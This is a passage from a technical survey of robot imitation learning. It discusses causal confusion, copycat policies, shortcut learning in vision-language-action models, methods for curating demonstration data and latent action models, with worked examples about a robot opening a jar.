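de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar), hopping on one leg (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on identical demonstrations, with one difference. Some networks could also see the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

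All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The rewards of policies trained without the extra cue approached the demonstrator's as demonstrations were added, while policies trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, where the extra cue was a number, the policy that saw it predicted the demonstrator's moves more accurately but played the game worse than the policy that didn't.

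Since the researchers planted the cue themselves, these tests show that confusion can happen but not how common it is. For more natural evidence, they cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019) in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Some policies received the car's own past positions, which are useful for driving but also reveal what the driver has just done. These policies predicted held-out driving better than the others, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But they covered only 145 units of distance against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the shorter distance is probably the more convincing result. Nobody had planted a cue, although the experiment does not directly show that the past positions caused the policies to fail in the way the brake light would.

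### Testing causes by intervening

Statistical tests on the recordings can fail to pick out the true causes. de Haan and colleagues showed this on MountainCar, where the demonstrator responded to two variables and the previous action was a misleading third. They measured how much information each variable carried about the demonstrator's next action. The true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits and the misleading one 0.654, so ranking the variables did not separate them. A standard method then measures how much each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. All three figures fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the variables was a cause. This happens because, under the task's physics, the previous state and action fully determine the current state, so the current state adds no new information even though the demonstrator is responding to it.

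An intervention gets around the problem. If someone switches the brake light on by hand while the road is empty, the driver doesn't brake, so the light cannot be his reason. The method in the 2019 paper automates this kind of test. Each of the n features in an observation either is a cause or isn't, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten features. Instead of training a separate policy for each set, the researchers trained a single network

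action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X is the list of features and G is a list of zeros and ones, called a mask. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero deletes a feature. The algorithm draws a new mask at random throughout training, and the network learns to act on whichever features remain.

The right mask still has to be found, and there are two ways to look for it:

- **Asking the expert.** The algorithm runs the policies, collects the situations in which different masks lead to the most disagreement, and asks the demonstrator what to do there. A pedestrian in the road with the brake light off would be a good question, because the mask that keeps only the light and the mask that keeps only the pedestrian give opposite answers.
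- **Trying policies out.** The algorithm picks a mask, runs the policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the reward, and the next trial favours the features that raised it.

Trying policies out worked better than asking the expert. On MountainCar and Hopper, after tens of episodes, it recovered the true causes and performed nearly as well as policies trained without the misleading cue. It also improved results in all three Atari games, where asking the expert did not help. Asking the expert did work on MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper for similar rewards.

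Practice can also keep a policy from responding to the wrong cue, without any explicit search for causes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy by comparing its own runs with the demonstrator's, did about equally well on Hopper with and without the misleading cue. But it needed about 1,500 episodes and did no better than chance on the Atari games.

These remedies give up some of the advantages of behaviour cloning. Trying policies out requires a score for each run, and with a real car it requires letting some bad policies drive. The method also works best if each feature describes one thing. When the researchers scrambled the MountainCar features so that every number mixed causes with the misleading cue, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. Camera images aren't divided into separate features, so for the games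 the researchers first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and this compression alone lowered performance somewhat.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that needs neither rewards nor questions to the expert. It relies on engineers usually being able to choose the state in which a task begins. For example, they could start a car with the brake light on and the road empty, a combination that normal driving rarely produces. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks a feature the expert was really using. But it still assumes separate features, and they tested it on only two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with an arm.

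### Policies that repeat their own last action

The previous action can be a misleading cue even when no light or number on the screen shows it, because any policy that sees several recent frames can work it out from how things moved between them. The policy may then learn to repeat that action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats its last action correctly predicts what the driver does in every frame of the recording except the one in which the driver sets off, but when it controls the car, it never sets off.

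A robot could get stuck the same way with the jar. When a demonstrator stops to wipe their brow during teleoperation, the log records a long run of frames in which the robot is still and its next action is to stay still. A copycat policy, which repeats its previous action, may never start moving again after such a pause.

Hiding the past from a policy removes information it needs, because one frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Wen and colleagues studied this trade-off with six simulated bodies, using only joint positions as observations, so that a policy had to compare two frames to estimate speed. They first tested for copying by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once for the demonstrator and once for the cloned policy. The network's error was between 3 and 38 times lower for the clones, so their behaviour was much more repetitive than the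 demonstrator's. One simulated walker fell because it kept its knee extended when it should have bent it, and some of the running robots never started to move.

Their remedy trains an opponent for the policy. An encoder turns the two frames into features, a decoder predicts the next action from these, and a third network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from the same features. The encoder and decoder minimise

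(error in predicting aₜ) − α · (adversary's error in predicting aₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the correct next action and α sets the strength of the second term. The encoder therefore gains by hiding the previous action. Hiding it completely would do harm, since the next action is usually similar, so the adversary also receives aₜ. The encoder then benefits only from removing what the previous action reveals beyond the next one. The full method also limits how much information passes from the encoder to the decoder.

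The table gives the average reward on four of the six bodies. The demonstrator was again a trained program, and it received the speeds as input.

| Simulated body | Clone, one frame | Clone, two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

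The second frame helped the plain clone in five of the six cases, so extra information does not always make a policy worse. Copying seems to keep the policy from getting the full benefit. The remedy recovered most of the missing reward for HalfCheetah but very little for Humanoid, where something else must be limiting the policy's performance.

The Hopper results also show that prediction error can be misleading. A version of the method with only the adversary had about ten times the plain clone's error on held-out demonstrations but earned more than twice its reward. The improvement was not yet significant when the policies worked from images, as most robots now do.

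Action chunking, where a policy predicts several actions at once, probably makes copying the previous action less useful. If the driver's action persists from one frame to the next 95% of the time, repeating it for 16 frames matches the whole chunk only about 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶), so the policy gains more accuracy from learning what triggers a change. This helps only with copying over time, and the policy can still rely on a misleading object in the image.

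### Causes missing from the recording

In the examples so far, the recording included the true cause along with the misleading cues. Sometimes the true cause is missing, as when the man knows from experience that a certain brand of jar has an unusual thread.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse this case with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box, and a model learns from records of which box he opened and what he found. When the model observes the expert opening box 1, it can correctly predict with certainty that box 1 contains the prize.

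The model fails when it has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in all its training data, the opened box contained the prize, so it predicts a prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is ½. The model treats its own guess as if it were an expert's informed choice, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

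The error comes from one term in the calculation. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happened next. A model that treats its own action as evidence computes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The term P(a | θ) is the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. It belongs in the formula only when an expert did the choosing. For the model's own actions, the correct version leaves it out:

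P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where do(a) marks an action that the model chose without knowing θ.

In the jar example, this can make the robot persist in a mistake. Suppose half of all lids unscrew clockwise and half anticlockwise, and the man, who knows which is which, turns the right way 95% of the time. A turn in the right direction fails half the time because lids are tight, and a turn in the wrong direction always fails. The robot wrongly guesses clockwise, and the lid doesn't move. With the first formula, it becomes 90% confident that clockwise is right, because it treats its own guess as a choice made by the man, who is rarely wrong. With the second, its confidence falls from 50% to 33%. After another failed clockwise turn, the figures are 99% and 20%. A robot using the first formula therefore keeps turning clockwise, while one using the second would try anticlockwise.

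The formula is easy to correct on paper, but the correction requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert and in what order things happened. With that knowledge, a robot can sensibly guess the hidden fact in proportion to its current beliefs, act as the expert would if the guess were true, and update its beliefs on what happens. Ortega and colleagues show that this is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a known method that converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions. The problem also shrinks when the robot's observations reveal the hidden fact, for example if the lid has an arrow on it.

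Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers a case in which the expert can see some of the variables missing from the record while others act as noise. The imitator needs the history to infer what the expert saw, but the noise also creates correlations between past and present that can mislead it. Shao's algorithm builds on methods that economists use to separate cause from correlation, and it has guarantees on how quickly it learns. These methods need assumptions about how the data arose, which are hard to verify for a person handling a jar at home. Missing observations also make it harder to infer a person's goals from their actions.

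### Masks and gaze in newer policies

Two methods from 2025 try to make policies that work from images ignore irrelevant parts of the scene.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests ACT, a policy that predicts chunks of actions, on a simulated two-armed robot. The right arm has to pick up a red cube and pass it to the left arm. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places on the table. With these cubes present, ACT completed the transfer in 89% of trials. When the researchers removed them, which should have made the scene simpler, success fell to 23%. The arm still touched the red cube in 87% of trials but lifted it in only 54%.

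Their method, Causal-ACT, applies the 2019 mask to the image features inside the network. It trains with random masks and then uses 50 trial runs to search for the mask with the highest reward. Causal-ACT succeeded in 96% of trials with the extra cubes and 82% without them. (The text of the paper gives 88% for the latter, but that is the table's figure for touching the cube.)

It is doubtful that the mask identifies causes. The network produces 153,600 image features, and 50 scores can't determine which of them matter. A policy with a random mask succeeded in 48% of trials without the extra cubes, so 25 of the 59 percentage points gained over ACT came without any search. Training with random deletions may simply discourage the network from depending on any one part of the image. Chen and colleagues prove that the demonstrator's rule can in principle be recovered even if the features aren't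 separate, but a short search may not find it.

The search also depends on where the trials take place. ACT did well while the six cubes were on the table, so trials in that setting would hardly penalise a policy for relying on the cubes. The trials have to break the link between the cue and the task, and someone must know how to do that.

Varying the training scenes can work better still. When the demonstrations contained one to six extra cubes, with each number equally common and the colours and positions changing, ordinary ACT succeeded in 91% of trials with no extra cubes. When the demonstrations always contained six, with colours and positions still changing, its success rate was only 34%. Varying the scenes requires new demonstrations and a good guess about what will change, whereas Causal-ACT reuses the old demonstrations. All of these results come from one simulated task with scripted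 demonstrations.

Human gaze offers a way to choose the relevant parts of an image without trial runs. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. For each frame, the method builds a gaze map with bright spots where the player was looking, plus fainter ones for where they looked shortly before and after. Training then minimises

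L = L_BC + λ · L_gaze

where L_BC is the usual cloning loss, L_gaze is the average squared difference between the gaze map and a map of where the image network is most active, and λ sets the balance between them. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

On the ordinary games, GABRIL scored 13.0% higher than plain cloning on average. On versions that displayed the previous action as a number on the screen, as in the 2019 experiments, the average gain was 27.1%, and scores improved in 14 of the 15 games. The abstract's figure of 179% compares GABRIL's gain over cloning with the gains of other methods, and is not an increase in score. The gaze data only partly made up for the effect of the misleading number. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the number on the screen still scored below plain cloning without it.

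Combining GABRIL with a method that uses gaze to control which parts of the network switch off during training raised the average gains to 22.7% and 32.7%. In two games, performance remained reasonable when only 20% of the data included gaze, which would make the method cheaper to use. The researchers also tested it in a driving simulator on ten tasks chosen because they could cause confusion. It improved on cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new ones.

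The theory behind GABRIL assumes that misleading cues do not affect where people look, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted. Gaze can also show which region matters without showing why. A driver who glances at the dashboard to check the speed would draw the network's attention to the brake light as well. The method isn't designed for the copycat problem. Eye tracking is also harder when a person moves around a real kitchen than when they sit in front of a monitor.

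### Shortcuts in large robot models

Vision-language-action models can still respond to the wrong cue, even though they train on far more data than any of these policies and receive an instruction that should specify the task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In a simulated test, all three models tested consistently went to pick up a coke can when instructed to put a spoon on a towel. Both tasks were in the training data, but they came from different laboratories' datasets, so the models probably inferred the task from the scene's appearance.

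A test with a real robot isolates the cause more clearly. The researchers fine-tuned π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. Either cue was enough to predict the right actions during training, and the model had come to rely on the camera angle rather than the instruction.

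OXE encourages this because it consists of many separate datasets, each with its own room, cameras and short list of tasks. Xing and colleagues measure the problem with the mutual information between the relevant factors u, such as the instruction, and the irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint. They scale it so that 0 means the two are independent and 1 means that each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no instructions and no viewpoints, this is

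Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of instructions and viewpoints within each dataset, measured in bits. If each dataset has one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, as in the π0 test. With four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints in each, every term is 2 bits, so C is 8 and Ī falls to a third.

More variety within each dataset therefore weakens the shortcut but does not remove it. In the second case, the viewpoint still reveals which dataset an episode came from, which narrows eight possible instructions to four. Only overlap between the datasets can remove the link completely, for instance if every laboratory films every task from the same range of angles.

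The kind of difference between laboratories' data may also matter. In OXE, instructions from different laboratories are fairly similar, while the images differ a great deal. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn large, simple differences first, which would explain why the models followed the scene instead of the instructions. Their supporting analysis uses linear models, so this remains a hypothesis for large networks.

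Collecting more data therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. With ten times as many episodes from the same separate laboratories, the viewpoint would predict the task just as well. A larger collection helps if it breaks the link between viewpoint and task, but it could make things worse if each new contributor adds another room with its own few tasks. The evidence covers models available by August 2025, and newer ones trained on better-mixed data may do better.

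Xing and colleagues recommend that people who collect robot data vary viewpoints and backgrounds within each dataset, keep both independent of the task, and repeat important conditions across datasets. They also found that carefully chosen alterations to existing recordings reduced shortcuts in π0, both in simulation and on a real robot. As with the extra cubes, someone first has to suspect which cue the policy is using.

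## Removing irrelevant behaviour from the training data

Behaviour cloning copies whatever the recordings contain, so an obvious way to stop a robot from imitating a demonstrator's brow wipe is to delete the wipe before training. Roboticists call this curation. People can curate fifty jar recordings by hand, but not a million robot episodes, so a program scores each piece of data and drops the pieces with the worst scores before the policy trains on the rest.

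A filter can remove whole demonstrations or single time steps. Removing a whole demonstration is simpler, but it can discard a minute of good unscrewing along with three seconds of irrelevant wiping. Removing single time steps keeps the unscrewing, but the program then has to classify each step separately.

Engineers want to remove flaws in how someone carried out the task, such as pauses, hesitation and jerky corrections. They also want to remove strategies that work for the demonstrator but fail when the robot copies them, even if the demonstration itself has no flaws. Finally, they want to remove near-duplicates, which are harmless individually, because thousands of them can outweigh the few recordings of a rare situation.

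### Keeping predictable demonstrations

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced DemInf, which needs only the recordings. It favours demonstrations in which the situation largely determines what the demonstrator does. The measure is the mutual information between the state S (what the robot observes) and the action A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

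H(A) is the variety of the actions overall, in bits, and H(A | S) is the variety that remains once the state is known. Suppose half the lids are tight and half are loose. A demonstrator who always twists tight lids and lifts loose ones scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. One who chooses between twisting and lifting at random scores 1 − 1 = 0. One who always twists scores 0 − 0 = 0, so doing the same thing regardless of the situation does not raise the score.

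To score individual demonstrations, DemInf goes through four steps:

1. Two neural networks compress every state and every short run of actions into a few numbers.
2. For each moment, the algorithm finds the k-th most similar moment in the dataset. The distance ρ between them is the difference in state or the difference in action, whichever is larger.
3. It counts the moments whose state lies within ρ (n_S) and those whose action does (n_A). The score is −ψ(n_S + 1) − ψ(n_A + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.
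4. It averages the scores over each demonstration and drops the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

If people acted differently in similar situations, the search has to go further to find moments that match in both state and action. The distance ρ is then large, so many moments fall within it and the score is low.

Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each from operators of varying skill. Filtering improved a policy for moving a can by over 10% compared with training on all the demonstrations. On a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, DemInf was the only method tested that did better than training on the full dataset. In tests with a real arm, they filled half of each dataset with deliberate mistakes and used DemInf to remove half of the demonstrations. The resulting policies beat those trained on a random half. For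 putting a pen in a cup, however, training on all 60 demonstrations worked slightly better than training on the half DemInf kept.

Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that DemInf can favour long pauses. While a robot stands still, its next action is very easy to predict. For example, two identical 100-step demonstrations might each average 1.0 per step. If one demonstrator also pauses for 50 steps to wipe his brow, and these steps score 2.0, his average rises to 1.33 and DemInf would drop the other demonstration first. The researchers recommend removing pauses beforehand. A hand rub that looks the same in every recording is also predictable, so it could raise the score.

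DemInf computes a score for every step but doesn't use it to delete individual steps. Steps score lowest around the grasp, because the exact moment the gripper closes is hard to predict. A filter on individual steps would therefore tend to keep the easy reaching movement and delete the grasp.

### Learning from the robot's own failures

A person operating a robot can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. When a policy copies this grip, the spoon tends to slip. Nothing in the recording looks wrong, since the demonstrator succeeded. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, use the robot's own attempts to find such strategies. Their method, Demo-SCORE, works as follows:

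1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it at several stages of its training, and record which runs succeed.
3. Train small classifiers to predict from the robot's state at a single moment whether the run succeeded. Each learns from the runs of one earlier stage, and the one that does best on runs from the last stage is kept for the next step.
4. Average its predictions over each demonstration, drop the demonstrations that fall below a threshold, and train a new policy on the rest.

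Demo-SCORE raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, with 30 trials per policy. It tended to drop demonstrations of approaching a strawberry from above or gripping a marker pen by the edge of its cap. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the policy trained on all the demonstrations never finished, while the policy trained on the filtered set finished in 20% of trials.

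A classifier can overfit to the runs it learned from, so checking it on runs from another stage is important. In a simulated peg task, average success fell from 94.4% to 88.5% without this check. The length of the deleted segments mattered much less, since deleting short chunks still gave 93.4%.

Because Demo-SCORE rates behaviour by whether the robot completes the task, it should leave harmless habits in the training data. A robot that wipes its brow and then opens the jar has succeeded, so the classifier should not penalise the wipe. The method also needs an initial policy that sometimes succeeds, although Chen and colleagues partly got around this in the jellybean task by scoring subtasks.

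Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, also start from trial runs, but they trace each outcome back to the demonstrations that contributed to it. They ask how the success rate would change if one demonstration, ξ, counted slightly more in training. Retraining the policy for every demonstration would take too long, so they estimate the answer with influence functions:

Ψ(ξ) = average over runs τ of [ (R(τ) / H) · Σ Σ i(a′, a) ]

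R(τ) is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failure, and H is the number of steps. The sums run over every action a′ in the run and every action a in the demonstration. The term i(a′, a) estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take a′ if a had more weight in training:

i(a′, a) = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here s′ and s are the states that go with a′ and a, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, ℓ is the cloning loss at the demonstrated step, and C is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The factor −C⁻¹∇ℓ estimates how the parameters would shift if that step had more weight, and the rest of the product measures whether this shift would make a′ more likely.

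A demonstration's influence rises when it encourages the actions in successful runs and falls when it encourages those in failed runs. If its total effect is 3 on a successful run and 5 on a failed one, its influence is (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, which makes it a candidate for removal.

In one test, the robot had to pull a book from a bookshelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Each motion usually appeared with its own background colour in the demonstrations, so a policy could learn to choose the motion by the background, which is a form of causal confusion. In front of a white background, which usually accompanied horizontal pulling, the original policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). CUPID traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulling in front of white. After filtering, the policy succeeded in 21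 of 25 trials (84%). Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

In another test, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the box, and the rest picked it up and placed it. The researchers changed the box's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. Demo-SCORE could not work because it had no successful runs to learn from. CUPID shifted the data towards picking the box up, and the new policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

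These are large improvements, but 25 trials per policy leave a wide margin of error. CUPID also tailors the data to the conditions of the trial runs. If the runs had taken place in front of the other background, it would presumably have removed vertical pulling instead. Like Demo-SCORE, it requires a robot to run a policy that still contains the bad behaviour.

### Deleting single steps

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) deletes individual steps from demonstrations without any trial runs. The aim is to remove a failed grasp, for example, but keep the good recovery that follows it.

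SCIZOR starts by training a network to look at two frames from a recording and guess how much time passed between them. It then compares this guess with the actual time:

V = T − Tₚ

where T is the actual interval, two seconds in the experiments, and Tₚ is the network's guess. A large V means that the scene changed less than it normally would in that time. If the man takes two seconds to lift his hand from the lid, wipe his brow and return to the lid, the first and last frames look nearly the same. The network might guess a quarter of a second, which gives V = 1.75.

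The algorithm spreads each interval's score over the steps inside it, then averages every step's score with the mean for the whole demonstration, because a clumsy operator probably affects every step. It stops using steps that score above a fixed threshold as training examples. A separate module groups short clips by their images and actions, and removes any clip that is almost identical to another in its group.

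In 200 demonstrations with flagged passages, the most common problems were slow motion, failed grasps or drops, and pauses. The gains from filtering varied widely:

| Dataset | Data removed | Gain in success over the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic | 29.6% | 5.4 points |
| Open X-Embodiment | 15.8% | 8.1 points |
| Sirius-Fleet (real robot runs with human corrections) | 7.9% | 32.9 points |

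SCIZOR did not beat DemInf on RoboMimic, where the quality labels apply to whole demonstrations, but it led by 19.2 points on Sirius-Fleet, where good and bad passages alternate within a demonstration. Single-step filtering therefore seems most useful when quality varies within a demonstration.

Removing near-duplicates is less clearly beneficial. When Zhang and colleagues used only duplicate removal on RoboMimic and deleted as much data as their full method, the success rate was 48.3%, compared with roughly 57% when training on the whole dataset. The full method largely avoided this drop because it removed only 0.3% of RoboMimic as duplicates. Repetition may help a policy learn a precise movement even when it adds no new situations.

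Because SCIZOR deletes steps that show too little progress, it might delete the man's hand rub even if he does it in all ten recordings. Two frames of the rubbing look alike however much time passes between them. For the same reason, it might delete stirring a pot or waiting for food to cook, which Zhang and colleagues name as a limitation. Their scoring formula also adds part of each step's score to the steps after it, so it may delete the start of a recovery along with the failed grasp.

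### When a sensible score picks the wrong data

Agia and colleagues report that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produces worse policies than choosing them at random. In the box task, for example, DemInf scored demonstrations of picking up the box lower because they varied more, and the policy kept sliding the box. On RoboMimic, DemInf kept the demonstrations with the best quality labels, but CUPID's policies consistently matched or outperformed DemInf's.

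How much data can be removed also depends on the task and the policy. For lifting a cube, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. For the nut-and-peg task, removing almost any demonstration made a diffusion policy worse, although filtering had improved a simpler policy on the same task in the DemInf experiments. A policy that can represent several ways of acting may learn more from imperfect data.

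Jerky motion seems like an easier target. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) propose a score that requires no training or trial runs. A Fourier transform splits the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations, and the score, W, adds up their power. After they removed the half of RoboMimic's can demonstrations with the worst scores, the rest had an average quality label of 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 3. Filtering with DemInf gave an average of 2.37, compared with 2.32 for CUPID and 1.99 for random selection.

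It is doubtful that W measures jerkiness, however. By a standard result, Parseval's theorem, adding up the power at all frequencies gives

W = Σ |X(Ω)|² = T Σₜ ‖x(t)‖²

where x(t) is the position of the hand at step t, X is its Fourier transform, and T is the number of steps. The right-hand side contains nothing about speed or smoothness. It grows with the length of the recording and with the hand's distance from the origin of the coordinate system. The score may therefore work mainly because less skilled demonstrators take longer. This would at least make it penalise the long pauses that DemInf favours.

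In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested seven scores for ranking demonstrations on a simple simulated task, carrying an object to a goal. In one dataset, 40% of the demonstrations had shaking, a pointless loop or a missing second half. In another, 40% opened the gripper too early and dropped the object. The table shows four of the scores. Detection is the probability that a score ranks a good demonstration above a damaged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

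| Filter | Detects shaking, loops and cuts | Detects early drops | Policy success after filtering out drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the motion | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Unusual actions (isolation forest) | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Similarity to the nearest demonstrations | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the typical path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| No filter | – | – | 36.0% |
| Perfect filter | – | – | 62.7% |

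The first two scores are based only on actions, and no score of this kind improved the policy when the problem was a drop. A smooth wrong action can look normal, since every successful demonstration also opens the gripper at some point. A man who smoothly turned a lid the wrong way would also get a good smoothness score. The fall from 36.0% to 27.3% is within the variation between the three training runs, so it isn't evidence that filtering by smoothness harms the policy. Bedi also chose the drops partly because they would be hard to detect from actions. The last two scores are more informative, because both detected drops fairly well but only one clearly improved the policy.

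In a second paper, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) used a more realistic simulator and a dataset with 16 good demonstrations and 64 drops. A score based on when the gripper opened detected drops best, at 0.804, but the policy trained on its selection succeeded in only 13.3% of runs. A score comparing each demonstration with the average good path detected drops less well, at 0.638, but its policy succeeded in 90.0% of runs. This contrast is hard to interpret because every filter kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, so even a perfect one would have kept 44 drops. A policy trained on the full dataset, with 80% drops, succeeded in 3.3% of runs, and it seems odd that cutting the share of drops to 73% at best would raise success to 90%. Unstable training may explain more of the result than the scores do. The average good path also came from demonstrations already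 known to be good, which an engineer with an unsorted dataset would not have.

Five scores that seemed to detect drops were largely measuring the length of the demonstrations. Demonstrations with drops ran for 500 steps and successful ones for about 325, and the scores separated the two groups perfectly. After Bedi cut all the recordings to 324 steps, the same scores detected drops at rates between 0.44 and 0.76.

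Giving each phase of a task its own score was never the best of the three strategies tested in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), even though a drop happens while the robot lifts the object and leaves the approach unchanged. The study split recordings of three simulated tasks into approach, descent, lift and transport. It ranked the demonstrations on each phase using the score that had worked best for that phase in preliminary runs, then averaged the four rankings to choose which demonstrations to keep. This strategy was the worst of the three on two tasks. On one of those two, it reached 22.7%, compared with 48.0% for one score applied to every phase and 30.7% for one score over the whole recording.

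Averaging the rankings across phases probably dilutes the evidence of a mistake in one phase. Suppose the rankings run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A demonstration with a drop during the lift ranks 0.1 for that phase and 0.7 for each of the other three, which averages 0.55. A good but slightly unusual demonstration ranks 0.9 for the lift and 0.4 for each of the others, which averages 0.525, so the filter scores it below the one with the drop. This argument applies less to SCIZOR, which can delete the bad steps without discarding the demonstration. The experiment is weak evidence that scoring by phase does harm, because results varied widely between training runs. On the second task, the same strategy gave 90%, 0%, 100%, 100% and 100%.

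### Video without action labels

All of these filters except the spectral score either use recorded actions or learn from trial runs and frames of robot recordings. Ordinary video has no recorded actions, so a latent action model tries to infer substitutes for them from the changes between frames.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, examine LAPO, a widely used model of this kind. It trains two networks together. An inverse model takes two successive frames, oₜ and oₜ₊₁, and produces a short code zₜ. A forward model takes the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame, ôₜ₊₁. Both adjust their parameters to minimise

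‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖²

The code is too small to hold the whole second frame, so the inverse model has to summarise what changed. If only a robot arm moves, the shortest summary is the arm's action. A policy can then learn to predict the codes from video, and a small decoder trained on a few recordings with known actions translates the codes into commands.

This scheme fails when someone walks past in the background, because the error counts every pixel equally. Suppose the man's hand changes 1,000 pixels between frames and the passer-by changes 10,000, each by a similar amount. Describing the passer-by then reduces the error ten times as much as describing the hand, so a short code will mostly describe the passer-by.

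Nikulin and colleagues tested this with four simulated bodies that run, hop or walk in front of moving videos while the camera shakes and the body changes colour. LAPO, which also used thousands of unlabelled recordings, did worse than plain behaviour cloning trained only on the few recordings with known actions.

They first tried to improve the model itself. Their version compares frames further apart, predicts a compressed description instead of every pixel, trains on randomly shifted and rotated images, and has a code of 8,192 numbers instead of 128. With the larger code, a model that cannot separate the action from the background can keep both, and a later step can then extract the action. These changes cut the error of a simple linear predictor, which recovers the true actions from the codes, to one-eighth. The resulting policies, however, were only slightly better than plain cloning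 on the labelled recordings.

Adding true actions while the model was learning its codes helped much more. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average and reached 44% of what cloning achieved with every action labelled. All the methods compared had the same labels, but the usual procedure uses them only at the end, to train the decoder, when the codes may already represent the wrong movement.

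Another possible remedy is to remove the background from the video. An object mask blanks out every pixel outside a chosen object, and segmentation software can draw such masks automatically by outlining the objects in each frame. This needs no action labels and would remove the passer-by. But someone has to decide which objects to keep, and a mask that shows only the hand would hide whether the lid turns. The mask also does not correct for camera shake, which makes the hand move within the image even when the man keeps it still. Nor would it remove the brow wipe, because the man wipes his brow with the same hand he uses to unscrew the lid.

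True action labels can separate movements that a mask cannot, such as those of the hand and the camera. They still wouldn't identify the wipe as irrelevant, since wiping is a real action. The labels are easier to get in simulation, where the labelled and unlabelled recordings show the same body. A video of a man opening a jar contains no robot actions to label. The nearest equivalent is a measurement of his hand, which engineers would still have to retarget to the robot.

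## The correspondence problem: matching behaviour across different bodies

Even when a recording contains no incidental behaviour, the demonstrator's body differs from the robot's. A man twisting a lid, for example, uses five fingers and a fairly short arm. A robot with a two-finger gripper and a longer arm cannot make the same movement, so it has to find one that matches his in some respect, such as the joint angles, the path of the hand or the final position of the lid.

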